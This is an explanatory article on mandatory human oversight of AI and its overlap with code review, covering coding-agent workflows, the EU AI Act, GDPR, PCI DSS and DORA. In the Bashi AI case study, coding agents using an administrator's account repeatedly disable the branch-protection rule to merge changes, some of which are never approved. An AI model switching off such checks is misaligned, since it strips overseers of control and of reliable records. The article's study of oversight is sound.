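# Mandatory human oversight and its effects on software engineering organisations

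## Mandatory oversight and ordinary code review

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to monitor an AI system and to correct, override or stop it when needed. Code review is an older software engineering practice in which someone other than the author examines a change to a program before the team accepts it. The two now overlap because AI systems write a large share of new code, and engineers who used to check a colleague's work often check AI-written code instead. Laws and binding standards increasingly require a competent person to oversee certain AI systems or approve certain software changes, whereas a firm could once drop such checks when it was busy.

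Some of these requirements are law. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and its main duties apply from December 2027. Other requirements come from standards that customers or auditors hold a firm to, and the rest are company policy, which the firm can change at will. Most measurements of code review come from companies and open-source projects under no specific AI oversight law, so they mainly describe review that no such law requires.

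### One change, from request to production

An imaginary firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and a customer complains that it marks people down for gaps in employment. An engineer describes the fault in two sentences and asks a coding agent to fix it. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and submits code with little human input, while older code-completion tools only suggest the next line or block. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop with outside tools. The software executes each action the model chooses, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the task counts as complete. Requests can also come from outside a code editor. According to Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an agent working inside the chat program Slack lands 65% of that team's product-engineering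 changes.

The agent submits its work as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes to be reviewed before they join the main codebase. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that the people responsible for the project review the pull request, then either merge it into the codebase or close it. In *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, Osmani (2026) lists the usual interruptions to this process: the automated tests fail, a reviewer leaves six comments, or somebody else's merge creates a conflict. Agents now do much of this follow-up too, so an author may return to a pull request that an agent has already revised in response to a reviewer.

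Wang and two colleagues describe the remaining steps in unusual detail in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). The team builds Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, and Claude writes about 90% of the product's code. Before a pull request is opened, the agent runs the tests and a second agent reads the changed lines without the first one's working history. Once the pull request is open, the full set of automated tests runs, and a failure blocks the merge. The next step is automated review, meaning code review by an AI system or other program. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on whether each finding is real, and a separate pass looks for security problems. A classifier then assigns the change to a risk tier, which determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it, though some parts of the codebase always need a person's approval.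 After approval, the change joins a queue, where the tests run again on the latest version of the codebase with the change applied.

Merging a change does not yet release it. The team puts a typical change behind a switch, lets Anthropic's employees use it first, then makes it available to users who take the newest version and later to those on the stable version. The change's author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn the feature off or undo the change.

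All of this is the policy of a company that sells the agent. Wang reports that merged pull requests more than doubled from June to September 2026, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. That is encouraging, but a team only undoes the faults it notices. The stated goal is for most changes to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author. This would break separation of duties, the rule that the person who makes a change may not approve it.

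Many teams use a simpler process, which *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (Osmani, January 2026) described as a first pass by review bots followed by a human sign-off. The imaginary firm works this way. Its sign-off is an approval gate, a step that blocks a change until a specified condition is met, in this case one engineer's approval.

Until recently, an approval on a pull request suggested that a person had given it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said the company's new automated reviewer would comment on changes but not approve them, because approval was "still a human call". By September, the code-hosting platform GitHub allowed its AI reviewer, Copilot, to submit approvals that count toward the number a project requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off until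 an administrator turns it on. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file in which a team sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the codebase and where Claude may approve. GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* explains that where a project requires approvals, the person who gave the agent its task cannot approve the result, so someone else must.

Code review is meant to find faults and, as Wang and colleagues note, to spread knowledge of the code through the team. Shared knowledge matters in practice because, according to Osmani's January article, an on-call engineer will struggle to repair code if its author cannot explain why it works.

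### What counts as oversight

Reviewing an agent's code resembles oversight, but oversight has a more exact meaning. The most useful working definition comes from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

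Oversight must be deliberate, so the framework requires an organisation to assign the role to someone and train them for it. An engineer who happens to notice a strange ranking has helped but is not an overseer. Several people may also share the work. Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer, where the AI system and its users do the job, from the oversight layer around it, which they divide into real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. With the applicant-ranking tool, a recruiter who overrides one bad ranking provides real-time oversight. A developer who studies months of rankings and retrains the model provides systemic oversight, and a compliance officer enforces what the law and the contracts require. One person may hold more than one of these roles.

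The framework also sets out what an overseer needs. To monitor, a person must have the relevant information, notice the warning signs in it, and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that would help. Gaube and colleagues call it an illusion of human control when an organisation assigns the responsibility without these means. They tried their template on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring exercise revealed a risk that it would be unclear which of two designated overseers was responsible. This suggests the template is useful for planning, but the exercise did not measure whether it reduced harm.

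Two other terms describe the person's position in the process. With a human in the loop, nothing takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the first phrase to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. People use it loosely, but Baum and Laux, who also helped write the framework, offer a test in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) that clears up most of the confusion. If the process would produce no result without the person, the person is in the loop. If it would still produce one, the person is on the loop. A system that waits for approval and a system that gives someone thirty seconds to object may look nearly alike on the screen, but only the second proceeds if the person doesn't respond.

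A single change goes through both arrangements. The required approval on the pull request puts an engineer in the loop. The engineer on call who watches the release is on the loop, since the software reaches users unless she acts. Baum and Laux would also count someone who reviews logs every week and corrects the system's future behaviour, and someone who sets the agent's limits in advance and revises them after seeing how it behaves. A policy file that specifies which code an agent may approve fits that last description fairly well.

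Baum and Laux then argue that oversight in the legal sense belongs on the loop, because the overseer must stand outside the process and be able to correct it. Many engineers will find this conclusion backwards. On this view, a person who has to click "approve" before anything ships is part of the process, and clicking without judgment does not make that person an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts the same account. Baum and Laux's account is a scholarly reading of the concept, and they say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. They allow one person to be both approver and overseer, but warn of conflicts of interest and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. As remedies, they propose a second, independent overseer further from the daily work, and tools that show approvers where independent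 benchmarks disagree with their judgment.

In code review, an enforced approval gate can guarantee that an approval exists before a merge. Whether the approver understood the change, and could have refused it, depends on the conditions under which they reviewed it.

### When a custom becomes a duty

Suppose the applicant-ranking firm has a launch on Monday, and its handbook says a second engineer must approve every change. On Friday afternoon, the fix for employment gaps is still awaiting review, and the only colleague who knows the ranking code is on a plane. The head of engineering tells the author to merge it and promises that someone will look at it next week. She is entitled to do this because the review rule is only a custom. Nobody records the decision, and if the code works, skipping the review has no consequences.

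*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes for slow software in open-source projects, where approval is often customary rather than required. Of the human-written pull requests that no third party had approved, 61% were merged anyway, 88% of them by their own authors. However, 95% of all the human-written pull requests had received a review or comment from another account, so missing approval is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks.

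Companies can also change their code review customs without a regulator's approval. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) reports that at the software firm Assembled, the median wait for a first review grew from 3.5 hours to more than 16 after engineers adopted coding agents, and that the firm built an automated reviewer to approve low-risk changes. It can be hard for outsiders to tell what a company's policy is. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, but Amazon denied having such a requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). The policy may be unclear to employees too. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of automated review, only 14% said their organisation had clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated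 code (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*).

Suppose that, on the Friday described above, a law had required a competent second person to approve every change to applicant-ranking software. The head of engineering could not have waived the review to keep the date. She could have postponed the launch, found another qualified reviewer, or used an emergency procedure if the law provided one. The firm would also have had to name its reviewers beforehand, so the colleague on the plane should have had a deputy. An inspector arriving a year later would need to be able to see who approved the change, which version they approved, and that they did so before the merge. If the team merged without approval, the firm would have broken the law and could be penalised even if the code was flawless. This liability probably changes behaviour the most, because when review was only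 a custom, skipping it had consequences only if something went wrong.

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a real case that falls between the two versions of that Friday. Manji studied his or her own three-person engineering team at Bashi AI, a London startup preparing for SOC 2, a security audit based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Neither the law nor SOC 2 required review by two people; the firm chose that rule as its evidence that changes were controlled. While administrators could still bypass the rule, 103 of 391 merges had both approval from another account and a passing test on the exact version merged. After the team enforced the rule without exceptions, all 263 merges into the main codebase had both.

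The few days in between resemble the Friday before the launch. During a security emergency, agents working through an administrator's account repeatedly switched the rule off, merged a change and switched it back on. Of the 17 merges that broke the rule in that period, 13 were approved afterwards and four never were. All 263 merges that followed had a valid approval, but for 71 of them the only one came from a coding agent using the technical lead's account. Neither the platform's records nor the lead's own could show whether a person had made the decision. The rule had become hard to waive, but the named person and the proof were still missing. These results cover one small team over two weeks of full enforcement, and no auditor had yet judged the evidence.

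### Building for oversight and working under it

An engineering organisation meets these duties in two ways, and the applicant-ranking firm has to manage both.

The first concerns what the firm sells. Under the EU AI Act the firm is a provider, an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Its customer is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its own work. The overseer is probably a recruiter at the customer who has never seen the code. She can do the job only if the firm's engineers have built ways for her to see why an applicant ranks low, override the ranking and stop the tool. The engineers therefore have to design and test oversight as a set of product features.

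The second concerns how the firm works. When its engineers use a coding agent, they provide the oversight it needs. The Act does not treat writing software as a high-risk use in itself, so an obligation to review the agent's code generally has to come from elsewhere, such as a sector's rules, a customer's contract or the firm's own policy.

Good code review does not provide human oversight of a system's decisions, or vice versa. Engineers can review the employment-gap fix carefully and still give the recruiter no override button, or build a good button without a second engineer reading the fix. Bashi AI has both kinds of review. Analysts at client funds review the credit memos its product drafts before they make the credit decision, and its own engineers approve changes to the product.

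Mandatory oversight and ordinary code review overlap when a firm decides which code needs a person's approval. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) wants agents to take over routine review but still reserves human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code for which a named person must bear legal accountability. At the applicant-ranking firm, the ranking code would very likely stay under human approval and the marketing website would not. Cases in between, such as a library that both use, are harder to decide.

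## Laws that require human oversight of AI systems

The EU AI Act covers the applicant-ranking firm because its product is used in recruitment. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use. Three of the Act's articles affect oversight. Article 14 governs how the firm, as provider, designs the product, and Article 26 governs how its customers, as deployers, use it. Article 4 requires all providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, whatever the system's level of risk.

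Articles 14 and 26 do not bind anyone yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the start to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, it postponed the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending law did not change the wording of either article, but it lets the Commission limit Article 14 where a product's own safety law gives equal protection. It also moves AI in machinery to the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028.

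The lawmakers' main reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards matter to engineers because a provider that follows an officially published one is legally presumed to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management. A team designing an override button today therefore has little guidance beyond the text of Article 14.

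### What the provider has to design

Article 14 first requires providers to build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The word "effectively" is probably important, since a stop button that nobody could reach in time would satisfy a checklist but still fail the requirement. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If the applicant-ranking firm can foresee that busy recruiters will reject everyone below a certain score without looking at the applications, it has to account for that in its design.

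The third paragraph ties the amount of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider can build in an override button, but it can only prescribe a weekly check of low-ranked applications, which the deployer has to do.

The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do. The left column below paraphrases the European Commission's *Article 14* page, and the right column gives features the imaginary firm might build.

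| The overseer must be able to | In the applicant-ranking tool, for example |
|---|---|
| understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect when it misbehaves | a list of known weak spots, and an alert when rankings shift suddenly |
| stay aware of automation bias | a screen that shows the application before the score |
| interpret the output correctly | the factors that moved an applicant up or down |
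| ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case | a control that moves an applicant and can also undo a rejection |
| intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | a stop button that leaves applications unsorted and rejects nobody |

All five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that its product needs less. The item on automation bias is the weakest, because the provider has to enable overseers to remain aware of the tendency, and a person who is aware of it can still approve hundreds of rankings without checking them. A regulator might use the general requirement of effective oversight to demand evidence that a warning changes behaviour, but it is unclear from the text whether the requirement extends that far.

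Article 14 is often described as requiring a human in the loop, but only its fifth paragraph requires a human to confirm a result before anyone acts on it. That paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera, and requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For every other high-risk system, a human on the loop can satisfy Article 14 if that person can do what the fourth paragraph lists. This fits fairly well with Baum and Laux's account of oversight.

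### What the customer has to do

The firm's customers, as deployers, take on their own duties on the same date. *Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It doesn't specify a number of overseers, a qualification or a minimum time per decision. Deployers can organise their own staff as they like, provided they follow the instructions for use and carry out the oversight measures the provider has identified.

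If a product's manual requires a recruiter to check a sample of rejected applicants every week, a customer who drops the check breaks the law as well as the manual's rules. Whoever writes the manual at the firm that sells the product is in effect writing part of the customer's legal duties. The firm may be tempted to write "a trained person must examine every ranking" instead of building a screen on which someone could do so, because the instruction costs much less. Article 14 limits this by requiring that people be able to oversee the product effectively, but it is hard to predict how strictly regulators will apply that requirement.

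Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and promptly inform the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first. The provider's engineers therefore need a channel for such reports and someone to answer it. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers in areas such as hiring must tell people when such a system is used in decisions about them.

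An engineering organisation can become a deployer by using tools other than hiring software. *Employment Spotlight*, a commentary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the employment category also covers systems for promotion and dismissal, for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance, and for allocating tasks according to individual behaviour or traits. A dashboard that scores each engineer's pull requests and feeds the scores into promotion decisions could well qualify, even if the vendor calls it a productivity tool. The company would then have to appoint a competent overseer for the dashboard, although Article 26 would not require one for the coding agent that wrote many of the pull requests.

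### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 is the only oversight-related duty here that covers an ordinary team using a coding agent, and it has applied since 2 February 2025. As amended, it still requires providers and deployers to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. They must consider what those people already know, where they will use the system and whom they will use it on. Under a new sentence, firms do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Accounts of the article's current content conflict, partly because the Commission originally proposed shifting the responsibility to governments and to the Commission itself, a change that the final law did not include.

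The old Article 4 required a firm to ensure a sufficient level of literacy only "to their best extent". The amendment removed that target level, but the duty was already one of effort, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, slightly overstates the change when it describes a shift from a duty of result to a duty of effort. A firm that trains its engineers on the mistakes its coding agent tends to make has probably complied with the amended article, even if one of them learned little from the session. Article 26 is stricter, since the person who oversees a high-risk system must actually have the competence.

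### Whether a coding agent is high-risk

A coding agent sold for writing software is not a high-risk system. The Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, or if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the Annex III list as exhaustive. The list covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and software development is not among the listed uses.

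Marketing can affect whether a tool counts as high-risk. In the draft's chapter on general principles, the European Commission says that a provider who presents a tool as suitable for almost everything, and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, has intended those uses too. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed tools and warns that it may be hard to escape. The presumption does not apply to an agent sold strictly for programming, but it might if the maker rebranded the agent as an assistant for the whole office and showed it sorting job applications in a demonstration.

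Agents that operate systems are harder to classify than agents that write code. Annex III includes safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only automation, convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An agent that restarts office servers overnight would presumably not qualify, but one that a water company relies on to keep its pumps at a safe pressure could. An agent that only drafts the pump software, which engineers then test and install, is probably not a safety component.

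When a coding agent writes part of the applicant-ranking tool, the Act's requirements apply to the finished tool, and the firm is as responsible for that part as if an employee had written it. From December 2027, Article 17 will require the firm to have a quality management system, with procedures for checking the design, testing the product and controlling its quality. Some of the agent's code will have to go through those procedures. But the Act does not separately require a human to read AI-written code, and Article 17 does not specify whether a person or a program must do the checking.

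The coding agent's vendor may also have obligations. Article 25(4), as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies tools or services "used or integrated in" it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Whether this covers a coding agent is unclear. On a narrow reading, the phrase covers only things that run inside the product, which the agent does not. On a wider reading, it also covers tools for making the product. The Act's recital 88 gives the wider reading some support, as it mentions tools for training, testing and "integration into software". Free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A cautious firm would ask the vendor for the agreement anyway, though a small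 customer may not be able to get one from a large AI company.

Engineers can also turn a harmless tool into a high-risk one. If somebody uses a general-purpose model to build an agent that sifts CVs, the organisation may become the provider of a new high-risk system. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) gives the same example. The organisation would then take on the design duties in Article 14 and a provider's other obligations. The original supplier stops being the provider of that system and normally has to help the new provider, for instance by disclosing known limitations. It does not have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One engineer could therefore create a compliance project in a few evenings, possibly without the legal department knowing.

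### Human approval does not change the category

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the applicant-ranking firm could not avoid the high-risk requirements by having a recruiter approve every ranking. Classification depends on the provider's intended purpose for the system, which a person's involvement does not change. Human oversight is itself one of the legal requirements for high-risk systems, so adding it cannot exempt a system from them.

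Article 6(3) provides a narrower exemption for systems on the Annex III list. A system qualifies if it poses no significant risk and meets one of four conditions, such as performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already completed, or only preparing for an assessment. Human involvement can help to show that one of these conditions holds. For example, a program that converts CVs to a common format before a recruiter reads them might qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, and a tool that ranks applicants by suitability very likely counts as profiling.

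The Commission would treat several AI systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and this expressly includes AI agents that work through linked steps. The firm could not avoid the rules by presenting its CV parser, scoring model and sorting routine as three harmless programs. A part can stay outside the rules only if it is truly separable and does not feed into the decision.

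A drawback of the Commission's position is that it makes no allowance for employers whose recruiters decide everything themselves and look at the score last. The alternative still seems worse. If human approval lowered a system's risk category, every provider would add an approval step, and regulators would have to work out which approvals were real in thousands of companies.

These guidelines are still a draft, and even a final version would not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. *High-Risk AI under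 the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, mentions no formal timetable. By early December there was no sign of a final version.

### Systems already on the market

The rule for systems already on the market may affect release plans more than the start dates do. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk duties apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, uses the phrase "substantially modified" instead, but the difference is probably harmless because recital 177 of the original Act treats the two ideas as equivalent in substance. The cut-off date is easier to get wrong, because the May draft by the Commission's officials still gave it as 2 August 2026, while the amended law ties it to the new start dates. Systems intended for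 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs do not change.

According to a recital in the amending law, the protection depends on when the first unit of a given type and model lawfully went on the market or into service. The provider may keep selling units of that model after the start date without new certification, as long as the design stays the same.

If the applicant-ranking firm releases version 5 in November 2027, it can still sell that version to new customers in 2029 without the oversight features required by Article 14. A competitor that launches an identical product in January 2028 needs those features, a quality management system and a conformity assessment (a formal check, before sale, that the product meets the Act's requirements). The exemption applies to "operators", which includes deployers, so the first firm's customers would not have to appoint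 a competent overseer for the tool either. This gives the firm a good reason to hurry a release in the autumn of 2027, when the reviewers are likely to be busy.

It also gives the firm a reason to leave the product alone afterwards, which is the more worrying incentive. The fix for employment gaps is probably too small to count as a significant design change, but a newly trained ranking model might count. So might a redesigned screen that explains each ranking properly, and the firm would then take on the full set of duties because it had improved human oversight. The Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't settle such cases, because it refers to changes that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment, and an older system has never had one. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the firm to patch the old model rather than replace it.

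Nobody knows how many firms will behave this way. Most business software changes every week, and a ranking model frozen in 2027 would soon look dated. Large customers can demand Article 14's features by contract, and discrimination and data protection law apply to both old and new systems. The incentive is likely to be strongest where a product changes slowly and its buyers ask few questions. An engineering team that wants to rely on the exemption should be able to show what the design was on 1 December 2027 and judge each later change against it.

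### Where human review does bring relief

Elsewhere in the Act, human review can remove a duty. Article 50(4) requires a deployer to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Piñeiro (2026) reported in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that the Act's transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The amending law changed only the paragraph of Article 50 on codes of practice, so the exception is unchanged.

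Source code would hardly ever fall under this rule, because firms do not publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. A public notice about a data breach or a payment network failure might fall under it. If an agent drafts the notice and an engineer checks it, the company can publish it without a label, provided it takes editorial responsibility. The article does not specify how closely the engineer has to read the notice, so a quick skim might count as human review. In that case, the company's responsibility for the text would be the only real safeguard.

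Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, which would normally include rejecting a job applicant. The restriction does not apply if a human really makes the decision. European data protection authorities have long held that token involvement is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. In its 2023 judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A firm that ranks job applicants could face the same argument whenever its customers follow the ranking almost automatically.

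Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The provisions on such decisions have been in force since February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can make regulations on which cases qualify. If a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must tell the person about it and allow them to comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. Organisations have more freedom to automate than under the EU's rule, as long as they offer these safeguards and the decision does not rest on especially sensitive data such as health records.

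California's privacy regulations set a more exact test for human involvement. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions such as hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal. Human involvement takes the technology out of this definition only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the resulting duties, which include giving notice beforehand and, with exceptions, offering a way to opt out.

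A recruiter's review can therefore have different legal effects in California and the EU. In California, the rules on automated decisions may not apply to her employer if she reads the application, understands the score and is free to disagree with it. Under the EU AI Act, the tool is still high-risk, and Article 26 already requires her to have the competence and authority to oversee it. California's test also depends on what she does in each decision, whereas Article 14 concerns what the product enables her to do. A firm that sells in both markets could use one screen for both, but its customers would need to know, for California, whether recruiters open the application before they accept the ranking.

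## Rules that require a person to review or approve software changes

The EU AI Act does not require anyone to read a coding agent's work, but other rules on software changes apply whether a person or an agent wrote the change. Most of the people who drafted those rules could assume that the author was a person.

Suppose a payment company licensed in the EU and listed in New York wants to change how its software calculates refunds. An engineer asks a coding agent to write the change and a second agent to review it. The second agent finds no problems, the engineer presses "approve", and the new code goes live without anyone else looking at it.

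Three sets of rules bind this company. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024) protects payment card data. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs the computer systems of financial firms, and Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 contains the details on software changes. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers financial reporting by companies listed in the United States. The UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI* binds only that ministry's engineers, but it is worth applying to the same case because it specifically covers AI-assisted code.

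| Rule | Central wording | Force | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, on manual reviews | "Reviewed by individuals other than the originating code author" | contract, usually with the firm's bank | an outside assessor, or the firm itself if it handles few cards |
| DORA's delegated regulation | "independence of the functions that approve changes" | EU law | financial supervisors |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 404 | "an adequate internal control structure and procedures for financial reporting" | US law, with the details left to audit practice | management and, at larger companies, an outside auditor |
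| SEGAS-00020 | "reviewed and approved by a human before reaching production" | internal standard | the department itself |

Only the Home Office standard requires a human to review every AI-assisted change. PCI DSS specifies who may review code only if the firm reviews it manually, and DORA's rules refer to organisational functions rather than individuals. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports and controls, but neither is likely to see the refund change.

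### Who the author is

None of these rules defines who counts as the author of AI-written code. The engineer's approval of the refund change looks independent if the agent counts as the author, but if she counts as the author because she set the task, she has approved her own work.

Standards bodies and firms tend to treat the engineer as the author. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles*, which are guidance and do not add to the standard, state that AI systems are not people and cannot take on responsibility, so a single human must answer for what they do. In the council's *The AI Exchange*, the security firm atsec described an internal policy that bars employees from using AI tools for authorship and makes the human author responsible for everything an AI service produces. The Home Office likewise treats AI systems as tools, not as team members.

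These statements are clearer about who is responsible for code than about who counts as its author. A manager can be responsible for a subordinate's code without having written it, and that responsibility does not make the manager unfit to review it.

The audit firm KirkpatrickPrice, in *PCI Requirement 6.3.2*, gives objectivity as the reason authors shouldn't approve their own changes. The engineer has a decent case that she is objective, because she did not write the code and so may see its faults more easily than an ordinary author would. But she did make the request. If she misunderstood how refunds should work, both agents probably worked from her misunderstanding, and she is unlikely to notice it when she reads the result.

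Separation of duties also protects against fraud. PCI DSS guidance explains that when a firm separates roles, two people would have to collude to hide something. An engineer who instructs both agents needs no accomplice. She could tell one to send small refunds to her own account and the other to ignore it. The fraud risk is the same whether she or the agent is the author, because she controls the whole change.

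### The card standard accepts automated review

PCI DSS's code review rules cover software that a firm develops or commissions for its own use, on systems that handle card data or connect to systems that do. Under requirement 6.2.3, the firm must review this software before release to find and correct security weaknesses. A note allows the review to use "either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both".

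Requirement 6.2.3.1 adds conditions for manual reviews only. The original author cannot be a reviewer, the reviewers must know about code review and secure coding, and management must approve the change before release. Under a further note, a person counts as management if the firm has formally made them accountable for releases and they neither wrote nor reviewed the code.

The second agent's review of the refund change is presumably automated, so the conditions for manual reviews do not apply. The review can satisfy requirement 6.2.3 if it checks the code against secure coding guidelines and looks for existing and emerging weaknesses, and the company corrects what it finds.

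If the engineer reads the code carefully and the company records her reading as the review, the conditions for manual reviews apply. If the agent counts as the author, she can be the reviewer, but somebody else will normally have to give management's approval. If she counts as the author, the company may need two more people, one to review the code and one to give management's approval.

So the company faces stricter conditions when a person reads the code than when nobody does. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this. They were probably thinking of tools that scan code for known weaknesses, and did not expect a program that could do most of a reviewer's job. An older version of the standard avoided this gap because its requirement 6.3.2, as SecurityMetrics explains in *Code Reviews*, called for someone other than the author to review the code, whether the review was manual or automated.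 SecurityMetrics, which sells security services, adds that automated tools are not enough by themselves.

PCI DSS does require human approval in its rules on changes. Requirement 6.5.1 calls for "documented change approval by authorized parties" before any change to the systems in use. The company could authorise the engineer who made a change to approve it, because the requirement does not exclude her. The accompanying guidance recommends that approvers have the authority and knowledge to understand a change's effects, and she may well have both.

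Requirement 6.5.4 is harder for her to meet. It separates roles between the systems where engineers develop software and the systems that customers use, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. Very small teams may use other controls that keep people accountable, such as separate accounts with different rights. But unless somebody else controls the release, the engineer can commission, approve and release the refund change alone, so it would probably pass the code review requirement and fail this one. An assessor would check by tracing recent changes back to their records, watching the process and interviewing staff.

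In its *AI Principles*, the council goes further than the standard and advises firms not to let AI give management-level approvals and not to automate the whole path from writing code to deploying it. It calls this keeping a human in the loop, but uses the phrase loosely to mean someone who is involved in the process as a whole and responsible for it, and who need not approve each change. For software patches, the council accepts anything from one blanket approval to a separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. An assessor could not fail the payment company solely for ignoring this advice.

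Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025), AI may help analyse data and documents but cannot be the assessor, and the human lead assessor remains responsible. A person must therefore judge whether a company complies with PCI DSS, even if no person has read its code.

### EU financial firms need an independent approver

DORA has applied since January 2025. Article 16 of the delegated regulation requires source code reviews, but it describes them as static and dynamic testing, which means examining the code both without running it and while it runs. The firm must analyse the weaknesses it finds, then adopt and monitor a plan to address them. Article 16 does not specify who reviews the code, so a second agent and a good set of tests might be enough.

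The article also applies, in proportion to the risk, to systems developed by staff outside the IT department. This provision matters more now that someone in accounts can ask a coding agent for a working program than it did when it mostly concerned elaborate spreadsheets.

The refund change does not comply with Article 17, which covers all software changes and requires firms to have mechanisms that keep the functions approving a change independent of those requesting and implementing it. The engineer requested the change, her agents implemented it on her instructions, and she approved it. Treating the agent as the author would not make the change compliant, because she would still have both requested and approved it.

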